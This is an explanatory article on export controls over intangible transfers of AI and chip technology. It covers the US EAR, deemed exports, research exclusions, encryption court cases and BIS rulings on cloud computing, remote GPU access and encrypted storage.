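# Export Controls on Intangible Transfers of AI Technology: Cloud Chip Design, Remote Training and Know-How

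## What export controls cover, and how an intangible transfer differs from a shipment

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or information to certain foreign countries or buyers. They cover weapons and "dual-use" products, which have civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and, since October 2022, advanced AI chips. Governments built these laws around physical goods that cross a border, but much of what matters in AI now moves in other ways. An engineer can email a chip design, a company can train an AI model on computers it rents in another country, and a specialist can take a job abroad. An intangible transfer passes on software, technical data or know-how without moving a physical object.

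In the United States, the main controls on dual-use products are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR matter a great deal for AI because they apply to American chips, software and designs anywhere in the world.

### How a control works

BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the EAR. They apply to everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made products. A foreign-made product can be covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, or if it was made using American technology or software. If the EAR apply, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the product is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

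The exporter then looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for advanced AI chips is 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. A chip, the program for designing it and the instructions for making it can therefore each have a separate entry. Products that are subject to the EAR but have no entry are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

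Whether a listed product needs a licence depends largely on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a United States arms embargo. It includes China, and the chip rules treat Macau in the same way. If controls depended only on the destination, a Chinese company could easily avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in a country outside the group. Some controls therefore depend on who the user is. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips still covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, even when the subsidiary operates elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

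An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what the exporter knows about how the buyer will use the item. The newest example is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer anywhere in the world if it knows, at the time of the sale, that they will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and it has also written standing exceptions that let exporters ship without applying.

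Three events can require a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, by any means. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within a single foreign country, as when a Malaysian bank that lawfully bought a server sells it to a neighbouring company. The rules apply to that sale even if the original exporter doesn't know about it.

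### Goods, software, technology and services

All these rules apply to an "item". The preamble to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the word covers commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines all three. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software and technology. Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", which includes a disk or a server. Technology is the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in any form, including a blueprint, a computer-aided design file, a spoken explanation or something a visitor learns by looking.

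Controls on technology are often narrower than this definition suggests, because many list entries cover only the information "required" for the controlled product. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or above. Production methods A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz or above. Only D and E are "required", so a company may teach A, B and C without triggering that control. Companies have to make this judgment for each manual and training course, which takes engineering expertise as much as legal expertise.

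A service is none of these three kinds of item. A cloud company that runs a customer's calculation sells the use of a machine that it keeps. It doesn't hand over a chip, a copy of a program or information about how to make either, and BIS held in advisory opinions from 2009 onward that selling this use was not an export. Other American rules do cover services, including the State Department's arms regulations, the ITAR, which control "defense services" alongside weapons and technical data. The EAR also govern some conduct directly. BIS refers to "items and activities", and one section bars Americans from supporting the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. But BIS has to write a specific rule for each kind of conduct it wants to control, while an item on the list comes under the licensing system automatically.

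This creates two separate difficulties, which public debate often confuses. When a file or an explanation passes to a foreigner, the law already applies. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes the State Department's position that American law treats controlled technology the same whatever form it takes and however it travels. Emailing a blueprint is an export, just as mailing a paper copy would be, and the difficulty is enforcement. When a customer only logs in to a computer abroad, there may be no transfer of an item, and the law has to change before anyone can enforce it.

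### What a control on goods relies on

Controls on goods work, to the extent that they do, because goods are physical. A chip has to cross a border, where an officer can open the box, and a buyer who passes it on no longer has it. Shipping it also creates records. Exporters file shipment data in a national electronic system, United States customs receives that data, and the carrier issues a bill of lading, which serves as both contract and receipt. BIS also has authority to make checks abroad before it grants a licence and after the goods arrive, though its officers must take care over the host country's law and jurisdiction.

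Chips can also be counted, so a regulator can limit how many are shipped. In January 2026 the Federal Register published licence conditions for sales of certain advanced chips to China. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume its maker ships to US customers, a limit that anyone with the shipping records can check.

Because chips differ in computing power, the EAR also measure them by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip that does twice as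 many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Regulators can also add up the TPP of multiple chips. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s.

A file, a login and a skill compare with a chip as follows.

| | Chip | File | Login | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | Customs can stop it | Crosses as network traffic | Commands and results cross; the chip stays where it is | Crosses with a traveller or over a call |
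| Possession | One holder at a time | Sender and recipients each have a copy | Many users share a machine that the owner keeps | Teacher and pupil both have it |
| Quantity | Units or TPP | One copy is enough | Computing time, which the provider meters | No unit |
| Paper trail | Customs filing and bill of lading | Email and server logs, if someone keeps them | The provider's accounts and logs | Contracts and travel records |
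| Inspection and seizure | Possible before and after shipment | Other copies survive | The provider can end access but cannot undo finished work | Nobody can take it back |

The law treats a file as an item like any other, but a file is much harder to control than a chip. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2018) points out that an electronic transfer may leave no clear physical footprint. This makes it harder for authorities to prevent an unlawful transfer or prove one afterwards. The burden of control shifts to the company, which may have to record every email, upload and download that contains controlled data. *Controls on intangible transfers of technology and additive manufacturing* (Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta) describes how a firm in a controlled industry may move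 such data between its own branches and suppliers many times a day. A cloud service may also keep the same data in several countries at once.

BIS has responded by basing its rules partly on who can read a file rather than where it is. Part 734 does not treat sending unclassified technology abroad or storing it there as an export if end-to-end encryption of a set standard protects it, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and the company does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. Likewise, anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will release controlled technology needs the same authorization as for sending the technology itself.

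Software or technology that its owner has made available to the public without restriction generally falls outside the EAR. The owner of a file can therefore often free it from control by publishing it, whereas an exporter cannot free machine tools from control by giving them away. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it kept this rule despite one commenter's objection that posting on the internet was a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the posting brief.

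Remote access means using hardware or software over a network from somewhere other than where it is located. The chip crosses a border once, lawfully, on its way to a data center, and after that it may serve customers anywhere without further involvement from customs officers. Bromley and Maletta list "measured service" among the defining features of cloud computing, and a provider that bills by use has to know how much each account consumed. CSIS also notes that a given stock of processors can run only so much at once. In these respects, remote access is easier to control than a file. But the government lacks the usage information, which is in a private company's records and may name a shell company as the customer.

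The January 2026 licence conditions cap shipments and also require the recipient of the chips to screen its customers rigorously, so that unauthorized parties do not get remote access. A regulator can check the cap by adding up shipments, but it would have to examine the recipient's business to check the screening.

**Skills.** Some knowledge, which scholars call tacit knowledge, is hard to write down, and people acquire it by doing the work. Bromley and Maletta retell two cases from the history of nuclear weapons that suggest how much it matters. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to explode their own, slightly longer than the original American project had taken, because they had to work out for themselves the practices that the documents didn't convey.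 Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked in the Netherlands as a metallurgist for the uranium-enrichment company URENCO. He returned to Pakistan with the blueprints of two centrifuges, a list of suppliers and personal experience, and used all three to start the country's centrifuge program.

On this evidence, Bromley and Maletta conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". They add that data and skill together still achieve less without controlled physical goods, which is a good reason not to dismiss controls on goods. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI, because weapons programs depend on rare materials and dangerous tests, whereas an AI engineer with enough computing power can try again the next day. In any case, customs law is poorly suited to controlling what people know, and Bromley and Maletta expect governments to need other tools, such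 as visa policy.

### Four channels for AI technology

*Chip design with hosted software.* Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to draw, simulate and check a circuit before a factory makes it. Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen uses this software on a server in Singapore. If she installed the program on her own computer, both the software and its licence key would be items, because BIS classifies a key under the same number as the program it unlocks. With the hosted version, she has only an account. The finished design file counts as technology, but she made it herself, so whether American law applies to it depends on the rules for foreign-made products of American software.

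*Training on rented chips.* A Chinese developer that cannot buy H100s rents several thousand of them in a Malaysian data center, sends its training data over the network and downloads the finished model. The chips never enter China. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing the limits on chip shipments through data centers in third countries. (Its announcement refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" chips, the term that federal agencies use for AI under Executive Order 14434.)

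*Transfer of weights or outputs.* Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company might copy its weights to an affiliate abroad, or a thief might copy them from its servers. A rival can also, without copying the weights, put many questions to the model through its public interface and train another model on the answers. BIS created a control-list entry for certain weights, 4E091, in January 2025, but it never enforced the rule that contained the entry and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed the entry in November 2026.

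People can take know-how across a border without carrying any documents. For example, an engineer who has spent years keeping large training runs from failing might join a laboratory in another country and teach her new colleagues what to watch for. If what she teaches is controlled technology, the conversation can require a licence. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in California can also need a licence to explain such technology to a foreign colleague in the same office.

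## From goods to know-how: controls on technology, 1976 to 2008

The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed the US president to restrict exports of technical data as well as goods, as Overly (1985) explains in *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979*. But officials spent most of their effort on long lists of products. In 1974 the Pentagon set up a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, to review this approach.

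### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, examined airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. In all four industries, the task force concluded that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered more to national security than the product itself. A country that learns to make jet engines, instead of just buying one, can build as many as it likes and improve on them, and nobody can take the knowledge back. The task force also found that buyers rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart, so an ordinary sale transfers fairly little know-how.

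The report ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. The most effective were those in which the seller took the most active part, often answering the buyer's questions for several years until the buyer could do the work alone.

| Effectiveness | Ways of transferring technology |
|---|---|
| Highest | Building a complete "turnkey" factory; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology fields |
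| Middle | Processing equipment, with or without know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; commercial visits |
| Lowest | Licences without know-how; products sold without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; sales literature; trade exhibits |

The task force admitted that its ranking was arbitrary, though the four industry groups had agreed closely on it. Members based the ranking on their experience rather than on measurement, and many were executives at companies that stood to gain from freer product sales.

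The task force wanted the government to stop controlling most products and to concentrate on three kinds of export: full sets of design and manufacturing know-how; "keystone" equipment, the special machine that completes a production line; and products that come with detailed instruction in using or maintaining them. A finished product would still need a licence if it was militarily important in itself, which officials should judge by what it allowed the buyer to do. Today's limits on AI chips, which are based on computing power, would pass that test.

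The task force had little faith in buyers' promises about end use. Sellers of large computers to Communist countries sometimes had to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly reports on how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that a company would rigorously police its own customer, or that such checks would reliably detect military work. Cloud providers have the same conflict of interest today when governments ask them to monitor their paying customers.

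The task force also did not expect controls to work forever. Their purpose was to preserve a lead, which shrinks as knowledge spreads. The task force advised approving exports that would advance the other country only slightly and refusing those that would let it skip years of work.

Congress adopted much of this in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act ordered the Secretary of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies and repeated Bucy's three categories almost word for word. It also barred the Commerce Department from writing rules that assumed safeguards against military diversion would work. The task force had hoped for shorter lists and quicker decisions, but the new list soon ran to about 700 pages. Some of the exporters it affected could not read all of it because part was classified.

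### The dispute over university research

A control on know-how also affects teaching and scientific discussion. Wallerstein describes the first clashes in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*. In February 1980, the government told the organizers of a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from Communist countries. That December, a Pentagon official suggested using export controls to restrict unclassified university research on fast chips. The presidents of five universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested that the science "cannot be put back into the bottle". In August 1982, the Defense Department blocked papers at an optics conference in San Diego with less than ten days' notice, and the conference lost more than 150 of its 626 papers.

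A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had been studying the problem since earlier that year. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology but very little of it through universities and open science. The panel was more concerned about the know-how a visitor gains from working on a research project for a long time, which is close to Bucy's point about active teaching.

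The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions at once:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was a dual-use technology involving production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources had equally secure controls.

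If research met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel would have allowed limited restrictions in the research contract. The government could exclude citizens of certain countries from the project and have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel opposed using export regulations for this purpose. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy.

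The Reagan administration largely accepted this position in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. If the government needs to control the results of federally funded fundamental research, it must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

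The policy has one exception, for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export-control laws are statutes, so the exception could remove much of the protection the policy offers. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the time, pointed out this loophole. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone. In practice, researchers' protection has come mainly from the export regulations themselves.

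### How the research exclusions work today

The EAR now contain two main exclusions for research. The first covers published information and software, as well as the steps that lead to publication. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a researcher can send a draft to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organizers of an open conference. In an official example from the 2011 edition, a scientist who sends a paper on a controlled subject to a publisher abroad needs no licence, because the planned publication will make her results public.

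The second exclusion covers technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It lets scientists discuss their findings with foreign colleagues before any paper exists. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion depends on the intention to publish, so a journal's rejection does not bring the research under control.

Researchers can lose this protection through the contracts they sign. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, warns its staff that the exclusion does not apply if they accept a sponsor's right to approve publication or limits on the citizenship of team members. The exclusion also covers only the results of research, and BIS states that it does not apply to controlled technology supplied for the research. If a chipmaker gives a university its confidential manufacturing data, showing those data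 to a foreign student may require a licence even though publishing the resulting paper does not.

Most published AI research fits easily within these exclusions. Suppose a team develops a new training method, discusses it with colleagues in several countries, posts a paper and releases the code for anyone to download. The fundamental-research exclusion covers the discussions, and the publication exclusion covers the paper and the code. Both exclusions apply to company research as well as university research.

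A company's secret training method is subject to the EAR, but it often needs no licence either. Most of the relevant list entries cover chips, chipmaking equipment and the technology "required" for those products, which does not include methods for training language models. The exclusions therefore matter more in practice for chip research, where an unpublished manufacturing process may well be on the control list.

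BIS can also narrow the exclusions. Under the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, certain files for making firearms remain controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to run on a 3D printer or machine tool. Encryption software is another exception, and it led to the court cases described below.

### Deemed exports

By 1983, Overly notes, the regulations already treated conversation, training and visual inspection of equipment as ways to transfer technology. But a disclosure inside the United States counted as an export only if the person making it knew or intended that the information would go abroad. The Commerce Department dropped this condition in 1994. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, regardless of what either party plans to do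 with it.

Take a chip factory in Oregon whose manager wants to show a newly hired engineer how the plant etches its most advanced transistors. The engineer is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Under the current rules, the company has to work through these steps:

1. Is the information subject to the EAR? Textbook knowledge of etching is not, because it is public. The plant's own recipe is secret, so it is.
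2. Is the recipe on the control list? The company looks for an ECCN that covers technology for making such chips.
3. Does the engineer count as a foreign person? US citizens and permanent residents do not, and neither do people with refugee status or asylum.
4. Which country does the rule assign her to? BIS uses her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If she had moved from China to Canada and become a Canadian citizen, the company would treat the release as an export to Canada.
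5. Would the company need a licence to send the recipe to that country? If it would, and no exception applies, it needs one before the demonstration.
6. Will the demonstration release the recipe? Walking past a closed machine may reveal nothing controlled. A control screen showing gas flows and temperatures could reveal a great deal.

The rule also applies to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the form that a computer runs. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from a university association, shows that the definition of "release" once included using, in another country, personal knowledge or experience gained in the United States. The present definition includes only inspections and exchanges that pass on technology or source code. An engineer who takes a job abroad and relies on her general skill may therefore release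 nothing controlled, which is one reason the United States has restricted some work by American staff since 2022.

The deemed-export rule uses citizenship as a rough guide to where knowledge will end up. It does not restrict sharing the recipe with a US citizen who plans to move to China. Restrictions apply only when that person discloses it to someone else or takes it abroad.

### What it took to convict John Reece Roth

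John Reece Roth was a professor at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, which is electrically charged gas. From 2004 he consulted for a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on an Air Force contract to use plasma devices to control the flight of military drones. His prosecution relied on the arms regulations, the ITAR, which also restrict giving technical data to foreigners inside the United States.

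According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth employed a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, on the project. The team at first tried to keep Dai away from the controlled data by having an American student handle it, but Dai eventually gained access to the weekly reports. Roth then proposed to replace Dai with an Iranian student. That proposal led him to the university's export-control officer, who concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from that phase of the project abroad.

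In May 2006, Roth traveled to China to give lectures. He carried a paper copy of a weekly report, a flash drive with other reports and a laptop containing a separate weapons-research proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. While in China, Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

The prosecution had to prove that the information was controlled, that Roth had exported it and that he had done so willfully. A Defense Department witness testified that the weekly and quarterly reports were unquestionably controlled. Roth objected that the project had not yet reached testing on military aircraft, but the court held that the controls covered every stage of developing a military product. The paper report, the devices and the email were evidence of the exports.

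Willfulness was the main legal dispute. Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the official list of military products. The court required proof only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and there was ample evidence of that. He had signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls, and both the export officer and his business partner had warned him about the China trip. Roth said he had never opened the proposal on his laptop, but the court upheld that conviction too, because the jury could infer from circumstantial evidence that he knew what the proposal contained.

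A jury had convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen export offenses. He received a 48-month prison sentence at age 72, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The case shows that the government can win a criminal conviction over know-how, but prosecutors had unusually good evidence: contracts, warnings and physical copies. If Roth had only described the results to a colleague over dinner, they would have needed a witness to the conversation. The EAR allow civil penalties without proof of willfulness, but investigators still have to find out that a transfer took place.

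### Encryption and the argument that code is speech

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a munition. President Clinton then transferred control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which required a licence to export it and counted posting it on the open internet as an export. Commerce controlled encryption software even after its author published it, though it exempted other published software.

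Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper on its method. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers read one another's code and it can express a method more exactly than English. He argued that requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, since someone who received the program could compile it and encrypt messages without reading a line.

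A federal district judge ruled for Bernstein against the State Department's rules in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the second ruling two to one. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline or adequate court review. It did not hold that all software was speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. A district judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003, when Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of prosecution.

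Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing code but needed a licence to export the same kind of code in electronic form. In 1998, a district court ruled for the government because it considered source code mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that its functional side could still justify regulation. It sent the case back for the district court to consider the new rules.

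CSIS cites the *Bernstein* cases to show that the First Amendment applies to source code. *Junger* is the stronger authority, since the appeals court withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*. But neither case settled whether the government may require a licence for code that its author wants to publish. Under the test the Sixth Circuit adopted in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the rule served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The courts also did not decide how to treat object code, and it is harder to argue that people use object code to exchange ideas.

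The government has a stronger legal position when it restricts secret technical data. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the arms export law against a First Amendment challenge. The jury instructions in that case had required prosecutors to prove that the documents were not in the public domain.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still distinguishes between paper and electronic copies. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk can be. The difference matters less now that BIS exempts publicly available encryption source code that meets certain conditions.

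### Europe extends its controls to electronic transfers

By the late 1980s, some people had realized that computer networks could weaken controls on technology. A December 1988 news article, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, describes a report warning that networks could carry circuit designs and details of manufacturing processes almost anywhere. American law already applied to such transfers, but the Bucy report had noted that some members of CoCom, the Western group that coordinated export controls during the Cold War, could control only products, not data.

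The European Union closed much of this gap for dual-use technology with Regulation 1334/2000, which took effect in September 2000. It defined "export" to include sending software or technology outside the Community by electronic media, fax or telephone. A phone call counted only if the speaker read out the relevant part of a document or described it closely enough to achieve much the same result.

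The United Kingdom's Export Control Act 2002 replaced powers dating from 1939. It also allowed the government to control technical assistance and electronic transfers of military technology. The main orders under the Act took effect in May 2004. The Act protects ordinary scientific communication and the publication of information unless a restriction is necessary.

These laws did not create a European equivalent of the deemed-export rule. The EU regulation applied when technology left the Community. Bromley and Maletta found in 2018 that member states still differed in how they treated the publication of research and disclosures to foreigners within their borders. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed on best practices for controlling intangible transfers in 2006, but each member still decides how to apply them.

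## Why using a cloud service was not treated as an export, 2009 to 2021

The laws described so far cover files and explanations that pass from one person to another, but a cloud customer can use a machine or program over the internet without receiving it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly mention cloud computing. BIS addressed it in three advisory opinions, which are letters that apply the regulations to the facts an applicant describes. In 2016 it added a rule on sending and storing encrypted files.

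### Renting out computing power: the 2009 opinion

In October 2008, an applicant sent the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) five questions about cloud computing and "grid" computing, in which a customer runs programs on a loose network of machines over the internet. The applicant said the software customers had to download was generally open source, and the provider could not see what programs they ran. BIS (2009) answered in a letter dated 13 January 2009.

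BIS held that the EAR did not apply to the cloud service itself, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, that transfer is an export. Unpublished manuals and consulting on how to use the system count as technology, so they are also subject to the EAR.

The applicant also asked about the results. A customer abroad might use an American server to work out a controlled design and then download it. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item abroad, and this authority belongs to a party that receives the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But BIS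 wrote that the customer cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States. BIS named nobody else in the letter who had to check whether the download needed a licence.

BIS had restricted remote use before. License Exception APP let companies export certain computers without applying for a licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The applicant argued that a cloud sends each job to whichever machines are free, so nobody can tell who has used a particular machine. BIS agreed that this made the condition impractical and held that it did not apply. By the same reasoning, the condition would still apply to a provider that gives each customer identifiable machines. This part of the opinion depended on how clouds worked in 2008, and BIS did not suggest that remote use was harmless.

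The letter left some restrictions in place. An American provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes awareness that such assistance is highly probable. Few providers would have had this knowledge, because BIS told them they did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and the applicant could not see what its customers were running. Treasury Department sanctions can also require a licence to provide services to certain countries and people.

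### Foreign technicians: the 2011 opinion

Administrators who maintain a cloud company's servers may see what customers store on them. If an administrator in California is a Chinese citizen and a customer has stored a controlled chip recipe, the deemed-export rule seems to require a licence. An applicant asked BIS whether cloud providers had to obtain one. BIS replied on 11 January 2011 in an opinion it lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports".

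BIS repeated that a provider of computing capacity is not an exporter, because it sends the user nothing. It concluded that the provider therefore makes no deemed export when its foreign administrator monitors or screens technology that a user has created.

Critics quickly objected to the second step. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (ExportLawBlog, 2011), the lawyer Clif Burns pointed out that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export even if he is not an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". The rule's wording supports Burns, since it applies even when nothing crosses a border.

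Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, considered who might be responsible if the provider was not. BIS had excused the provider, and the administrator presumably could not export information to himself, which left only the customer. An American customer could in theory ask about the nationality of every technician before signing up, but service contracts generally did not cover the subject. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) also concluded that the first two opinions put the burden of compliance on the user.

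The opinion made practical sense, because a provider with thousands of customers does not usually know which of their files contain controlled technology, whereas each customer can find out. But BIS based its answer on the definition of an exporter, not on who was best placed to comply.

### Using software without downloading it: the 2014 opinion

By 2014, software companies were letting customers run programs on the seller's server instead of installing them, which is called software as a service. An applicant asked whether the 2009 reasoning covered an online store where customers could use every feature of a program but never received a copy.

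A standing exception let sellers send certain encryption programs to private customers abroad, but it did not cover government customers outside a listed group of countries. The applicant also asked the harder question of whether a seller needed a licence to let one of those governments use such a program on a server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered both questions in the industry's favour. When a foreign user sends data to an American server for processing and receives the results, the program stays on the server. BIS therefore found no export of software and no basis for requiring a licence, even for the governments in question. BIS added that a seller could export the program to a private company in any country except Sudan, Syria, Iran, Cuba and North Korea so that the company could set up such a store there. A government's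 use of the program through that store would not be a reexport.

*ExportLawBlog's Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* used Adobe Photoshop as an example. A foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server works with it exactly as someone who has installed it at home does, so BIS's distinction depends entirely on where the copy is.

Whether a cloud service involves an export can depend on its technical details. The *National Law Review* warned that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's computer to make the service faster, perhaps without the user noticing. This sends software to the user, so the EAR apply to that part of the service. Morgan Lewis (2014) cautioned that cloud companies could unknowingly come under export rules through common industry practices. BIS noted that a hosted program might export technology even when no software was exported, for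 example if it displayed controlled manufacturing data to its user.

### The 2016 rule on encrypted data

The three opinions helped providers, but customers could still break export rules by storing their own files in the cloud. The law firm Hogan Lovells explained that saving a controlled file to a cloud server abroad was an export, just like emailing it there. Companies could do this by accident. Villasenor described an American provider that opens a data center in Europe and starts moving American customers' work there at busy times of day. The customers might be breaking the law daily, and neither they nor the provider would be likely to know. Villasenor proposed that providers let customers choose where their data went, perhaps at a slightly higher price.

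BIS chose a different solution, which took effect in September 2016. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

1. The material is unclassified.
2. End-to-end encryption protects it, so that nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can read it.
3. The encryption meets a named federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or works at least as well.
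4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country. The 2016 text also named Russia.

BIS's first draft would have prohibited any decryption between sender and recipient. Companies pointed out that their own systems often decrypt and re-encrypt a message along the way, for instance to connect to a private network. So the final rule allows this inside a company's "security boundary", as long as the boundary lies within one country and no third party gets the means of decryption. Data must therefore be encrypted before they cross any national border. Companies also noted that internet traffic may sit briefly on servers in China or Russia without the sender's knowledge, and BIS clarified that data in transit do not count as stored. But BIS refused to accept encryption just because it was "commercially reasonable". A company that doesn't use the federal standard must make sure its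 encryption is equally effective.

Nobody can read an encrypted file without decrypting it, so BIS shifted control from the file to the key. Under section 734.19, a person needs a licence to hand over a key or password if sending the technology itself would require one and the person knows that the handover will release the technology. BIS had first proposed to define the release of a key as an export in itself, but it dropped the idea after commenters warned that companies might then have to treat every key as a controlled item, separate from the data it unlocks.

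Section 734.15(b) covers the person who uses the key. If a hacker steals a password and copies a controlled file, the hacker has caused the release and is liable even without knowing the file was controlled. The company that stored the file is not liable for the theft unless it conspired with the hacker or knew what the hacker would do.

The State Department followed with a similar rule for military technology, reported in *State Department publishes long-awaited ITAR rule on encryption and other excluded activities* (Krauland, Rathbone and colleagues, December 2019).

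### A design file stored in Ireland

Suppose a chip company in Texas backs up a controlled design file on a rented server in Dublin. It encrypts the file to the federal standard on its own network, uploads it and keeps the key in Texas. Since 2016 this has not counted as an export, even if the company would need a licence to send the readable file to Ireland. A technician in Dublin, of any nationality, can copy the encrypted file without receiving any technology.

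The company then hires a contractor in India and sends her the key, which requires the same permission as emailing her the design. If it gives the key to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office, it makes a deemed export to China, even though the file is still in Dublin. If the company had chosen a server in Shanghai for its backup, it would have lost the rule's protection upon upload, because it would have intentionally stored the file in a D:5 country.

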